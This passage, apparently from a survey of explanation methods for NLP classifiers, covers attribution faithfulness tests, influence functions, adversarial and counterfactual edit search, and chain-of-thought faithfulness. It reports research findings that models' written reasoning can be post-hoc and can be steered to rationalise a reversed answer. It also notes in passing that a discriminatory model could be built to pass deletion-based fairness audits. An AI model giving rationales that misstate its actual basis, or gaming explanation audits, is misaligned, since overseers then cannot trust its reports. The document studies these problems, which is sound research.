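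Integrated Gradients and Shapley values are linear, so the attribution for a difference between two functions equals the difference between their attributions. A program that already has a word's scores for football and rugby can therefore subtract one from the other. With gradient lengths, the program has to subtract the gradients before measuring the length, because a word's gradients for the two logits might be equal in length but opposite in direction. Subtracting the lengths would then give zero, even though the word strongly separates the classes.

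It also has to use logits rather than probabilities. Suppose other words give football a logit lead of 1 over both rugby and politics. Adding "match" widens the gap between the probabilities of football and rugby from 0.36 to 0.45, but only because politics loses its share of the probability, while the gap between the football and rugby logits stays at 1.

Anchors does not fit this scheme. Madsen and colleagues point out that it can explain only the class the model predicted, whereas the other methods let a user choose the class.

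### Scores for generated text

An attribution explains one number, so anyone applying it to generated text has to choose which number to explain. Sundararajan and colleagues explained the probability of each output token separately. When a model translated "good morning ladies and gentlemen" into German, most of the credit for "und" went to "and", and most of the credit for "Morgen" to "morning". Anchors can explain whether a particular word appears in a translation. Ribeiro and colleagues found that a model's Portuguese translation included the feminine "esta" for "this" whenever the English text contained "This is" and "question", whose Portuguese translation is a feminine noun.

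Per-token explanations become unwieldy for long answers. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) instead uses the prompt-only scores described earlier, testing them on six language models and seven prompts. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) uses sentences as its units. Its test gives the model only the selected sentences and checks whether the new output still supports the original claim, then removes those sentences and checks again. The second check is hard to interpret because the model may produce the claim from its training, even if it relied on those sentences the first time.

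### Testing whether word scores are faithful

Planting a known shortcut in the data, as Bastings and colleagues did, gives a test with a right answer. Most other tests edit the text and observe the model. For a chosen set of words $R$ and a model score $s$, two common measures are

$$\text{sufficiency} = s(x) - s(\text{only } R), \qquad \text{comprehensiveness} = s(x) - s(x \text{ without } R)$$

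A good explanation should have low sufficiency, because the chosen words alone preserve the score, and high comprehensiveness, because removing them lowers it.

Sufficiency and comprehensiveness can disagree completely. In Lopardo and Garreau's review with "good", "not" and "bad", the anchor "good" has perfect sufficiency because that word alone keeps the prediction positive. It has the worst possible comprehensiveness for this classifier because removing it leaves "not bad" and the prediction stays positive.

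Another measure, infidelity, compares the change in score that an attribution implies with the actual change, and averages the squared error over a set of edits. For "not bad", the gradient's scores of 3 and 2 correctly give the effect of deleting either word alone, so their error is 0. The Shapley values are off by 2 each time, for an average squared error of 4. If the test deletes both words together, the Shapley values correctly imply a drop of 1, while the gradient scores imply a drop of 5, for a squared error of 16. Each method does best on the edits that match its own definition of importance.

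Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prove that any two of these three measures can rank a pair of explanations in opposite orders. After comparing eight such criteria, they argue that the disagreement arises because the criteria test different claims, not because of measurement error. A highlighted word could mean that the prediction depends on it, or that it is enough to support the prediction, and a test can check only one of these claims at a time. On this view, whoever runs the test has to decide which claim the explanation makes and justify that choice by the explanation's purpose.

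Lenders in the United States must tell rejected applicants the principal reasons for the decision. Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed choosing these reasons using Shapley values that compare the applicant with an approved reference profile. The rules require the reasons to be accurate, which narrows the choice of test, but they allow more than one method of selecting them.

Deletion tests can also mislead because the score may fall when a text with missing words is unlike anything in the training data, even if those words were unimportant. LIME and SHAP have the same problem when they compute their scores. Madsen and colleagues report that someone could exploit this by building a discriminatory model that behaves well only on such altered texts and so appears fair.

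*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) therefore counts scores as faithful only if they predict the effects of specified edits and the model's training covered texts edited in this way. It concludes that gradient methods fail the first condition and deletion methods fail the second. Meeting both requires changing the model's training, which a post-hoc method cannot do.

Some tests use softer edits, randomly blanking out parts of each token's vector but keeping more of the vector when the token has a high score. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) points out that this can make comparisons between methods unfair, because a method that gives higher scores overall keeps more of the text. The paper therefore fixes the expected share of the text that remains.

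### How far the methods disagree in practice

Attribution methods often give different results on real examples. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, cite a study by Krishna and colleagues that compared six methods on four tasks. The median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Sarpong and Commey trace such differences to choices that users rarely see, such as the baseline, the path from it to the input, and what it means for a feature to be absent. They conclude that every attribution method relies on assumptions and propose that researchers report these choices with the scores.

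Disagreement between attribution methods doesn't by itself show which one is wrong. Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025), in *Explanation Bias is a Product*, looked for systematic errors by training two classifiers, BERT and the newer ModernBERT, on random sequences of 20 tokens with random labels. There was nothing to learn, so no position should have stood out. They trained each model ten times per dataset, recorded where six attribution methods placed the most important token, and measured how far these positions were from an even spread on a scale from 0 to 1.

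On BERT, the plain gradient scored 0.39, 0.53 and 0.44 on the three datasets, compared with 0.15, 0.11 and 0.23 for Integrated Gradients. Since both methods explained the same models, the models alone can't account for the difference. In all six combinations of model and dataset, the method that differed most from the others also had the strongest position bias. Agreement between methods may therefore be weak evidence of reliability, although methods that share an assumption can share an error.

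Kamp and colleagues also checked whether sufficiency and comprehensiveness would reveal the plain gradient's bias. Both scores were close to zero for every method. This was a hard case for the two measures, because deleting words has little effect on a model that has learned nothing. But the result shows that a biased explanation of a poor model can get a good sufficiency score.

Realistic edits test explanations more directly. In *Connecting Attributions and QA Model Behavior on Realistic Counterfactuals*, Ye, Nair and Durrett (2021) examined a question-answering model that correctly answered "yes" to a question about two documentaries. Integrated Gradients highlighted both occurrences of "documentary", which suggested that the model had compared them. Changing one or both to "romance" should then have changed the answer, but it stayed "yes" every time. Across their tests, scores for pairs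 of words predicted the model's behaviour better than scores for single words, which fits a task where the model has to match a question with a passage.

An attribution method can work well on one kind of edit and poorly on another. In *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) applied SHAP to features inside the language model GPT-2 Small, using the dataset that contains the comedy line. They compared pairs of texts that differed by a known edit. SHAP identified the features behind an inserted sentiment with a score of 0.792, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, but scored 0.520 for deleted sentiment. These scores are for internal features, not words, but they suggest that attributions may be particularly poor at explaining a prediction that depends on something missing.

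A word ranking that is right for one model may be wrong once the model is retrained. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that no feature ranking can be faithful, stable and complete at once when features carry overlapping information. For example, if "funny" and "hilarious" usually appear together, one classifier may rely on "funny" and an equally accurate one on "hilarious", and then no single ranking of the two words can be right for both classifiers. The result concerns rankings across models, so it doesn't rule out a faithful explanation of one fixed model.

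### Estimating what a training example did

"Which training examples mattered?" is just as ambiguous. The most direct version of the question is what would happen if someone removed an example and trained the model again. Retraining the model for every example takes far too much computation, so influence functions estimate the result.

Let $L(z, \theta)$ be the loss on example $z$ for a model with parameters $\theta$. Training on $n$ examples finds the parameters $\hat\theta$ that minimise the average loss. The estimate for removing an example $\tilde z$ takes four steps:

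1. At $\hat\theta$, the gradient of the average loss is zero.
2. Removing $\tilde z$ subtracts $\frac{1}{n}L(\tilde z, \theta)$ from the average, so the minimum moves to new parameters $\tilde\theta$, where the gradient of what remains is zero.
3. If the move is small, the gradient of the original average at $\tilde\theta$ is about $H(\tilde\theta - \hat\theta)$. Here $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how the loss curves. Setting this equal to $\frac{1}{n}\nabla L(\tilde z, \hat\theta)$ gives $\tilde\theta - \hat\theta \approx \frac{1}{n}H^{-1}\nabla L(\tilde z, \hat\theta)$.
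4. Multiplying this move by the gradient of the loss on the text $x$ that needs explaining gives the change in that loss:

$$L(x, \tilde\theta) - L(x, \hat\theta) \approx \frac{1}{n}\,\nabla L(x, \hat\theta)^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla L(\tilde z, \hat\theta)$$

A positive result means removing the example would increase the loss on $x$, so the example helped. In a simple model whose only parameter is the average of 100 numbers, the formula's estimate of the shift from removing one number is only 1 percent too small.

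The derivation is harder to apply to neural networks because it needs a loss that curves upwards in every direction around $\hat\theta$, and a network's loss may not. According to Madsen and colleagues, Koh and Liang deal with this by adding a constant to the diagonal of $H$ until the method works. The estimate can also be unstable, because training pushes the gradients of training examples towards zero and the formula multiplies by those small numbers. For each text, approximating the part with $H^{-1}$ takes about as much computation as one pass of training over the whole dataset. The program then has to compare the result with the gradient of every training example. Guo and colleagues reduced the computation by searching only a subset of similar examples.

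TracIn avoids $H$ by following the training process itself. When the model takes a training step on $\tilde z$ with learning rate $\eta$, the loss on $x$ falls by about $\eta\,\nabla L(x) \cdot \nabla L(\tilde z)$. TracIn adds up these products over checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training:

$$\text{TracIn}(\tilde z, x) = \frac{1}{b}\sum_{t} \eta_t\, \nabla L(x, \theta_t) \cdot \nabla L(\tilde z, \theta_t)$$

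where $b$ is the number of examples in each training step. The result estimates how much an example helped along the way. This may differ from the effect of removing it, since another example could have taught the model the same thing. The method also requires saved checkpoints, which a user of someone else's model may not have.

Representer points explain the logits instead of the loss. Let $h(x)$ be the vector that enters the model's last layer. If training penalises large weights in that layer with strength $\lambda$, then at the minimum the logits are exactly a sum over the training examples:

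$$f(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \alpha_i\, h(z_i)^{\top} h(x), \qquad \alpha_i = -\frac{1}{2\lambda n}\,\frac{\partial L(z_i)}{\partial f(z_i)}$$

An example contributes a lot if its vector is similar to that of $x$ and the model still fits the example imperfectly. This calculation is more stable than influence functions but covers only the last layer. A model trained without the penalty first needs a new last layer that imitates the old one. Yeh and colleagues made this replacement with little effect on the model's predictions.

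In the removal test, one of the two main tests of these methods, researchers delete the training examples with the highest influence and retrain the model. Han and colleagues did this for influence functions on BERT and found that removing the top 10 percent hurt performance significantly more than removing a random 10 percent or the bottom 10 percent. This supports the method for text, although the test measures performance on a whole test set rather than the explanation of a single prediction.

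In the label-correction test, researchers mislabel some training examples (10 percent in Koh and Liang's version) and count how many the method finds. On an image task, representer points found about as many as influence functions, and correcting the examples found with representer points improved the model more. TracIn found more wrong labels than either method in tests on images. In their 2021 survey, Madsen and colleagues found only anecdotal results on text for representer points and TracIn.

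They also object that the label-correction test measures how much an example affects the model's prediction for that same example. A user who asks about the comedy line wants to know how other reviews affected it, and a method could be good at finding wrong labels but bad at measuring the effect of other reviews.

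## Formal analysis: what change to the text would alter the prediction

Running an edited text through the classifier shows whether the prediction changed, but not whether it should have. The questions "What would break the prediction?" and "What is a valid opposite example?" differ in whether the prediction should change.

### Four outcomes of an edit

Suppose the classifier is right about the original text. An edit may or may not change the true label, and it may or may not change the prediction, so there are four possible outcomes.

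| | Prediction stays positive | Prediction becomes negative |
|---|---|---|
| **True label stays positive** | Harmless variation: "this year 's best and most unpredictable comedy" | Adversarial example: "the year 's finest and most unpredictable comedy" |
| **True label becomes negative** | Missed change: "the year 's worst and most unpredictable comedy" | Counterfactual: "the year 's worst and most predictable comedy" |

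All four predictions are invented. The missed change is the intermediate step in Madsen and colleagues' counterfactual, where "positive" still had a probability of 0.59.

The taxonomy has a question for adversarial examples, where a classifier reacts to a change that doesn't matter, but none for the opposite error, where it fails to react to a change that does. Some users would need that second question. A moderator, for example, might want to know whether someone could turn a harmless comment into a threat without changing the filter's prediction. The closest resource is a contrast set, a collection of texts that people have edited slightly, often to change the true label. Madsen and colleagues don't count contrast sets as explanations because people write them without using the model, but running a classifier on one would still reveal changes it misses.

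The table fits less well when the classifier's original prediction is wrong. If the classifier gets "handsome but unfulfilling suspense drama" wrong, an edit that flips the prediction but not the true label corrects an error rather than causing one. With three or more classes, the label and the prediction can also both change and still disagree.

A program can find the right column by running the classifier, but a person has to find the right row. In *Truth or Twist?* (2025), Wang, Nguyen and colleagues asked 90 native English speakers to label texts that language models had edited to change the true label. For the dataset that contains the comedy line, people judged that the label had changed in only 42 to 73 percent of cases, depending on the model and the prompting method. The annotators agreed with one another only moderately (0.55, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

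The researchers also tried 15 models as judges. Even the best judge differed from people by about 23 percentage points on average. When Llama 3 70B both wrote and judged the edits to film reviews, it counted about 86 percent as successful with one prompting method, while people counted 42 percent. The models that classified ordinary texts most accurately were often poor judges of edited ones.

### Four ways to search for an edit

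Two of the survey's methods look for adversarial examples, and two look for counterfactuals. Madsen and colleagues illustrate each with an invented result for the comedy line, which starts with a probability of 0.91 for "positive".

| Method | Edited line | Invented probability of "positive" |
|---|---|---|
| HotFlip | "the year 's finest and most unforeseeable comedy" | 0.08 |
| Semantically equivalent adversaries | "the best and most unpredictable comedy this year" | 0.13 |
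| Polyjuice | "the year 's worst and least unpredictable comedy" | 0.11 |
| MiCE | "the year 's worst and most predictable comedy" | 0.04 |

**HotFlip.** Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *HotFlip*, use gradients to avoid trying every possible swap. They represent each position in a text as a list with one entry per vocabulary item, which is 1 for the word that is there and 0 for every other word. Replacing the word $v$ at position $t$ with $\tilde v$ switches one entry off and another on, so the slopes for those two entries give an estimate of how the loss will change:

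$$\mathcal{L}(\tilde x) - \mathcal{L}(x) \approx \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial x_{t,\tilde v}} - \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial x_{t,v}}$$

A large positive estimate means the swap should push the model away from the right answer. One run of the model and one gradient computation give the estimates for all possible swaps. For an eight-token line and a vocabulary of 30,000 words, testing each swap individually would take about 240,000 runs.

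To change several words, HotFlip uses a beam search. It keeps the most promising few edited texts, computes new gradients for each, adds another swap, and repeats. Madsen and colleagues point out that making one swap at a time can miss words that affect the prediction only in combination, as in a double negative.

Ebrahimi and colleagues worked mainly with a news classifier that reads individual characters. Changing "mood" to "mooP" in a story about Soweto switched the classifier's prediction from World, at 57 percent, to Science/Technology, at 95 percent. Typos like this rarely confuse people, whose median accuracy was 87.5 percent on the original stories and 85.7 percent on the altered ones.

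Swapping whole words is riskier, because replacing "good" with "bad" should change the prediction. The researchers therefore required both words to be the same part of speech and to have similar vectors, with a cosine similarity above 0.8, where 1 means the vectors point in the same direction. They also ruled out changes to very common words such as "the". Under these rules, HotFlip found only 41 adversarial examples with one or two swaps, or 2 percent of the film reviews that the classifier had labelled correctly. A user who asked what would break one of this classifier's predictions would therefore usually have learned that the search found nothing under these rules, although the invented "finest" example makes such edits look easy to find.

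**Semantically equivalent adversaries.** Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Rules for Debugging NLP Models*, look for paraphrases that change the prediction. A separate paraphrasing model gives each candidate $\tilde x$ a probability $q(\tilde x \mid x)$ of being a rewording of $x$. Long sentences get low probabilities however good they are, so the method compares this value with the probability of simply repeating the original:

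$$S(x, \tilde x) = \min\left(1, \frac{q(\tilde x \mid x)}{q(x \mid x)}\right)$$

If the paraphrasing model gave the original comedy line a probability of 0.010 and the reordered line 0.0087, the score would be 0.87. The method considers only paraphrases that score at least 0.8 and change the prediction, and returns the one with the highest score. It can reorder a sentence, which word swaps can't, and it doesn't need the classifier's gradients. However, generating the paraphrases takes a lot of computation.

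Both methods use a threshold of 0.8 as an indirect check that the true label is unchanged, in place of a person's judgement. HotFlip's rules allowed a swap from "exudes none of the charm" to "infuses none of the charm". The review is still negative, but the new phrase is not really a paraphrase of the original.

**Polyjuice**, by Wu and colleagues, writes edits and tests them in separate steps. A version of the language model GPT-2, trained on pairs of original and edited sentences, writes the edits. A filter then keeps those that change the classifier's prediction most, giving less weight to changes that SHAP scores would already have suggested. Users can choose the type of edit. *Improving Classifier Robustness through Active Generation of Pairwise Counterfactuals* (2023) used eight types, including negation, deletion and shuffling phrases.

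The training pairs are a weakness because they don't exist for every classification task, as *TIGTEC* (2023) points out. *AutoCAD* (2022) adds that Polyjuice doesn't aim for a particular label, so people still have to label its output. Madsen and colleagues question Polyjuice's faithfulness because the classifier plays no part in writing the candidates. Any edit that passes the filter shows something true about the classifier, but the most informative edits may never have been among the candidates.

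**MiCE.** Ross, Marasović and Peters (2020), in *Explaining NLP Models via Minimal Contrastive Editing (MiCE)*, use the classifier throughout the search. They first train a second model, the editor, by hiding the words with the largest gradients in each training text and having the editor fill the gaps when given the text's label. To explain a prediction, MiCE then takes these steps:

1. Hide some of the words with the largest gradients in the text.
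2. Give the editor a different label and generate 15 ways to fill the gaps.
3. Run the classifier on the results and see whether any of them gets the new label.
4. Use a binary search to find how small the hidden share can be, up to a maximum of 55 percent.
5. If nothing works, continue from the three most promising texts, for up to three rounds.

On film reviews, MiCE changed every prediction and altered an average of 17 percent of the words. On multiple-choice reading questions, it changed 91.5 percent of predictions and altered 33 percent of the words. Hiding random words instead of using gradients to choose them also changed every film review prediction, but altered 26 percent of the words, so the gradients mainly made the edits smaller there. In a typical 230-token review, 17 percent is about 40 words, which is a lot to show in one conversational reply.

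MiCE also lets the user choose the foil. Ross and colleagues illustrate why this matters with the question "Where can you find a clean pillow case that is not in use?", whose answer is "the drawer". The edit removes "not" if the foil is "on the bed", and changes "clean" to "dirty" if the foil is "in the laundry hamper".

### What counts as the smallest edit

Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, give the usual definition of a counterfactual as the solution to

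$$\arg\min_{x'} d(x, x') \quad \text{such that} \quad f(x') \neq f(x)$$

where $f$ is the model and $d$ is a measure of distance between texts. The answer depends on the choice of $d$. Replacing "best" with "worst" is a small edit if $d$ counts words, but it reverses the meaning. Moving "this year" to the end of the line changes more words and hardly affects the meaning.

Ordinary text has too many possible edits to check them all. A method can show that its edit changes the prediction but generally can't show that no smaller edit would, so researchers measure how much of the text changed instead.

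Edits should also be fluent. Otherwise, the prediction may change only because the text looks unlike anything the classifier was trained on. Ross and colleagues checked fluency by measuring how well a language model could guess each hidden word before and after the edit, and found little difference. However, *Flexible text generation for counterfactual fairness probing* (2022) reports that some of Polyjuice's sentences still contained placeholder words such as "BLANK".

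Several edits can also be equally small. In the earlier "not bad" example, deleting either word makes the prediction negative. A user who sees only one of these edits might conclude that the deleted word decided the prediction. Of the two remaining texts, "bad" is a plausible short review with a negative true label, but "not" isn't a review, so people may be unable to label it. A fluency requirement would exclude the edit that leaves only "not", but a longer review may have many fluent edits of the same size.

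Users usually have little control over which edit a method finds. Madsen and colleagues give the example of a search that replaces "unpredictable" with "unforeseeable" because that swap causes the largest error. Learning that changing "women's chess club" to "men's chess club" also flips the prediction might be more useful. Polyjuice gives users some control over the type and place of the edit, and MiCE gives them some control over the target class. But a user who already suspects a problem with gender can change the word and run the classifier.

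### Disagreement over the terms

Many researchers define counterfactuals by the prediction alone, regardless of whether the true label changes. Balkır and colleagues require only a minimal change to the input that changes the model's output. Anand, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Explainable Information Retrieval*, similarly define contrastive explanations as examples that differ slightly from the input but get a contrasting prediction. Calderon and Reichart also count adversarial attacks as counterfactuals. Another survey, *Interpretation of Black Box NLP Models* (2022), introduces counterfactuals as similar to adversarial examples and describes MiCE's output as "another form of counterfactual".

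MiCE's formal definition of an edit requires only that the classifier predict the chosen label. Giving the editor a different label makes it more likely to change the text's meaning, but MiCE doesn't check that the meaning has changed, so some of its edits may be adversarial examples.

In *Truth or Twist?*, Wang and colleagues explain part of the confusion by separating two uses of counterfactuals. An edit meant to explain a prediction has to change the prediction, while one meant to create new training data has to change the true label, because a mislabeled example would teach the model an error.

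Defining counterfactuals by the prediction alone lets a program identify them without human judgment. This definition is enough for a user who only wants to know where the classifier's prediction changes. But it groups edits that reveal a fault with edits that show the classifier working correctly, so a user looking for faults still needs to know the true label.

### Asking how a concept affects predictions

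Some users want to know how a concept, such as a film's genre, affects the classifier's predictions, rather than what a particular edit would do. Calderon and Reichart distinguish these questions ("How does C impact Y?") from questions about what would have happened if one text had been different. For a single text, the concept's effect is the difference between the model's output for the original and its output for a version in which only the concept has changed. Averaging these differences over a dataset gives a global effect.

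It is hard to decide what changing "only the concept" means. Turning the comedy line into a line about a horror film could mean replacing just the word "comedy". But a reviewer of a horror film might also have written "terrifying" instead of "unpredictable". That word should change only if the user wants to include the effect of genre on how people write. Which features depend on genre can't be determined from the text alone, so someone has to make an assumption about it.

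Comparing existing reviews avoids writing new ones, but reviews of different genres may also differ in who wrote them. Suppose fans write 80 percent of the comedy reviews and 20 percent of the horror reviews, professional critics write the rest, and the classifier gives fans' reviews an average probability of 0.8 for "positive" and critics' reviews 0.4, whatever the genre. The average is then 0.72 for comedies and 0.48 for horror films, a gap of 0.24, even though genre has no effect on the predictions. Comparing fans with fans and critics with critics would remove the gap. Justifying that comparison requires knowing that the type of reviewer is related to genre and also influences the text.

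Calderon and Reichart explain that researchers usually write down such assumptions as a causal graph, a diagram of what influences what. They then adjust for confounders, which are factors like the type of reviewer that distort the comparison. To obtain the changed versions, researchers can have a language model write them, match each text with a similar one in which the concept differs, or alter the model's internal vectors. Calderon and Reichart consider these methods more faithful because they are based on causal theory. Balkır and colleagues note, however, that the causal relations between features are hard to specify. If the graph is wrong, the estimated effect may be wrong too.

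### Counterfactuals written by language models

Language models can now write edits directly, including edits meant to explain their own predictions. Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, tested seven models in a setting where they could find the true minimum. They described people and houses using two to four attributes, such as age and education, and asked each model for a prediction, for example whether a person earned more than $50,000. Because they ran the models on every combination of attributes, they knew the smallest change that would flip each prediction. They could then calculate how much further a model's own counterfactual went:

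$$\text{excess distance} = d(z, z') - d(z, z_{\min})$$

Here $z$ is the original case, $z'$ is the model's edit, and $z_{\min}$ is the nearest case with a different prediction.

When the researchers simply asked for a counterfactual on the income task, the edits changed the prediction 97 percent of the time. But across all three tasks, only about 3 percent matched the smallest possible change. When o3 had to describe a house it would value at more than $1.5 million, it chose the largest one available, with five bedrooms and 10,000 square feet, 46 percent of the time. This flips the prediction but gives almost no information about where the model's decision boundary lies.

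Asking for the smallest possible change caused the opposite problem. On the income task, only 36 percent of the edits now changed the prediction, because most were too small. Exact matches across the three tasks rose to about 15 percent. Random variation in the predictions doesn't seem to explain the failures. When the researchers reworded the income task in 50 ways for one model, 91 percent of its failed edits failed with every wording.

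Kalyvas and colleagues got better results on ordinary text. They asked ten models with between 1 billion and 72 billion parameters to classify film reviews, then to edit each review minimally to change the model's own prediction. The edits succeeded about 3 percent of the time for the smallest model and up to 96 percent for larger ones. Across this test and a second one on whether one sentence follows from another, each doubling of model size raised the success rate by about 12 percentage points.

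The two studies probably got different results because they used different tasks. Reversing a review's obvious words of praise or blame is often enough to flip a prediction, while the income task requires a model to know the exact age or level of education at which its answer changes. Kalyvas and colleagues also measured only how close an edit stayed to the original, not how close it came to the smallest edit that would work. In one of their illustrations, a model changes "dull, predictable, and failed to engage the audience" to "engaging, enjoyable, and pleasantly surprising", which flips the prediction but doesn't show which of the three complaints mattered. Both studies used models much weaker than the strongest ones now available, so the exact rates may be out of date.

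The wording of the request can make edits look better without making them more faithful. Kalyvas and colleagues sometimes asked the model to list the important words first and then change only those. For the largest Qwen model, this raised the closeness of edited film reviews to the originals from 0.78 to 0.89, where 1 means no change, but lowered the success rate from 94 to 83 percent. For most models, the edits also fell more often on passages people had marked as evidence. A user who judged edits by how sensible they looked would probably prefer these.

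Repeated attempts help more reliably. In *iFlip* (Wang, Wang and Feldhus, 2026), a language model edits a text to get a target label from a separate classifier. If the edit fails, the model tries again with feedback, which can be the classifier's confidence, a list of important words, or written criticism. On news topics, a single prompt to Llama 3.3 70B changed 42 percent of predictions, while repeated attempts with all three kinds of feedback changed 97.5 percent. Similarity to the original texts also fell, from 0.71 to 0.46. The percentages count any change of class, so an edit intended to turn a business story into a sports story would count even if the classifier labeled it world news.

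The content of the feedback sometimes mattered less than the chance to try again. In a test on pairs of sentences, revising without feedback changed 51 percent of predictions. Pointing the language model to the words with the highest SHAP scores raised this to 59 percent, but pointing it to random words raised it to 67 percent. Stopping after the first success was also important, because later revisions sometimes undid it.

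High flip rates and small edits don't guarantee a useful explanation. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) points out that neither measure captures whether people can use the explanation to predict what the model will do.

### When the output is not a class

All these definitions depend on a prediction that either changes or doesn't. For this reason, Kalyvas and colleagues limit their conclusions to tasks with two classes. If a chatbot summarises a review, almost any edit to the review will change some words in the summary, and random sampling can change them even without an edit.

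As one solution, Madsen and colleagues suggest applying a classifier to the generated text, for example to decide whether it is offensive. A "flip" then means that the output moved from one class to the other. However, the explanation now covers two models, and an edit may cause a flip only because the classifier misclassified an output that hadn't changed in any important way.

Random sampling makes a single comparison unreliable. Suppose a chatbot's summary of the comedy line is favourable in nine out of ten runs, and an edit reduces this to six out of ten. The majority result has not flipped, but the edit may have had a considerable effect. The user would learn more from seeing both rates than from a yes or no.

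The true label also needs a replacement, because a request for a summary has many acceptable answers. A person can still judge whether an edit should have affected a particular property of the output. For instance, replacing "best" with "finest" shouldn't make a summary less favourable. Once the user has chosen a property, the four outcomes apply again.

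## Formal analysis: what a written rationale can and cannot report

Word scores and edited texts come from running the classifier or computing its gradients. A rationale doesn't have to involve either step, so readers can't tell from a sentence like "Unpredictable comedies are funny" alone whether it has any connection to the classifier.

### Selected passages and free text

Extractive rationales stay closest to the input. Balkır and colleagues describe them as snippets of the text that trigger the original prediction. They resemble feature attribution, but the method usually selects or rejects text instead of scoring it, and it picks continuous passages instead of treating each word separately. For the comedy line, an extractive rationale might be "best and most unpredictable". Running the classifier on that passage alone would show whether the passage is enough to produce the prediction.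 People can also mark passages to explain their own labels, but those selections show their reasons, not a classifier's.

A free-text rationale can include words that aren't in the input. For example, the comedy line doesn't contain the word "funny" or any claim about comedies in general. Nejadgholi and colleagues list novelty among the properties a rationale might need, because a language model can add information from its training. But the model can also add information that is false or that the classifier never used.

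Free text can also express how words relate. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, gives a fact-checking example in which the name "Rodney" appears in both the claim and the evidence. Highlighting the name marks it as important but doesn't show that the match between claim and evidence mattered, which a sentence can state. But free text is harder to test. Atanasova, Camburu and colleagues (2023), in *Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations*, point out that tests designed for word scores don't transfer directly, because a rationale has no one-to-one link to the words of the input.

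### One sentence, three claims

The taxonomy's question about rationales specifies only a format, not what the rationale should be about. For example, "Unpredictable comedies are funny" could answer three different questions.

| Reading | What would make it right | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | "Unpredictable" raised the probability of "positive" | Change the word and run the classifier again |
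| Justification | Calling a comedy unpredictable is a reason to read the line as praise | Ask people who read film reviews |
| Background knowledge | Unpredictable comedies tend to be funny | Compare comedies |

Suppose deleting "unpredictable" lowers the classifier's probability only from 0.91 to 0.90, while deleting "best" lowers it to 0.40. A rationale that cites "unpredictable" is then a reasonable justification for the label but a poor account of what caused it. With another classifier, the two figures might be swapped. The rationale would then cite the right word, even if most unpredictable comedies were dull and the justification was therefore weak. It could still overstate what the classifier learned, which may be only that "unpredictable" often appears in positive reviews.

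The readings conflict more when the prediction is wrong. "Handsome films are a pleasure to watch" would be a weak justification for labelling "handsome but unfulfilling suspense drama" positive, but it could be an accurate report of the classifier's mistake. A writer who wanted the best argument would defend "negative", and so explain a prediction the classifier didn't make.

### Answer first, rationale first, or both together

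If a model gives its answer and then writes a rationale, the rationale can't have influenced that answer, but it can still describe the cause correctly. If the model writes the rationale first, it becomes part of the input for the answer and may influence it. Step-by-step text written before the answer is called a chain of thought.

Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2025), in *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale*, distinguish causal faithfulness, which means that the answer depends on the rationale, from explanatory faithfulness, which means that the rationale reflects how the model decided. A rationale can be explanatorily faithful whether it comes before or after the answer, but it can be causally faithful only if it comes before.

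A third arrangement trains one model to produce the answer and the rationale together. The same internal computation can then shape both, but it doesn't have to. The model could base the answer on "best" and the rationale on "unpredictable". If the model writes one token at a time, only the part it writes first can influence the other.

Atanasova and colleagues compared four set-ups, which used joint or separate models and wrote the rationale with or without a label. One set-up writes a rationale for every possible label, and a prediction model then chooses the label it gives the highest probability. For the comedy line, this set-up would compare a case for "positive" with a case for "negative". None of the four was consistently more faithful than the others.

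Writing first doesn't guarantee influence either. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, looked for the final answer inside five small language models before any reasoning appeared. They recorded each model's internal vector at the last token of the prompt, averaged these vectors separately for questions that later got a "yes" and a "no", and took the difference:

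$$w = \mu_{\text{yes}} - \mu_{\text{no}}$$

If the vector for a new question points in a similar direction to $w$, the model should go on to answer "yes". On judging whether a social interaction was acceptable, this method scored above 0.99 for every model, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation of the later answers. On logical deduction, where written reasoning helped accuracy most, it scored between 0.69 and 0.88.

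The researchers then added multiples of $w$ to the internal vectors while the models generated text. This often reversed the answer, more often than random changes of the same size did. Sometimes the reasoning changed to fit the new answer. In one example, the reasoning for the reversed answer included the claim that Lionel Messi is a basketball player.

The models usually reached the same answer without the written reasoning, but misleading reasoning could change it. Replacing the reasoning with three dots changed at most 20 percent of answers in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task. Replacing it with misleading reasoning changed more than half of every model's answers on one task, spotting anachronisms.

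How much the text matters also depends on training. Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Analysing Chain of Thought Dynamics*, compared models' answers before and after reasoning, mostly on tasks where reasoning brings little benefit. Models trained on a stronger model's written reasoning changed their answer in 65 percent of cases, compared with 25 percent for ordinary instruction-tuned models and 24 percent for models trained to reason by reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs.

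Lewis-Lim and colleagues also found that reasoning can influence an answer without accurately describing its basis, and the reverse. In some models, reasoning that left out a misleading cue still raised confidence in the answer the cue suggested. In others, the reasoning mentioned the cue, but confidence in that answer was already high before the reasoning began.

### A separate model as the writer

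A classifier that outputs only labels can't write a rationale, so another model has to do it. For example, Rajani and colleagues built CAGE by training the language model GPT on multiple-choice questions, their answers, and explanations written by crowd workers. When CAGE explains a classifier's prediction, it receives only the predicted answer from the classifier.

This puts a strict limit on what the rationale can report. Let $x$ be the text, $\hat y$ the predicted label, $f$ the classifier and $r$ the rationale. If the writer sees only $x$ and $\hat y$, then

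$$P(r \mid x, \hat y, f) = P(r \mid x, \hat y)$$

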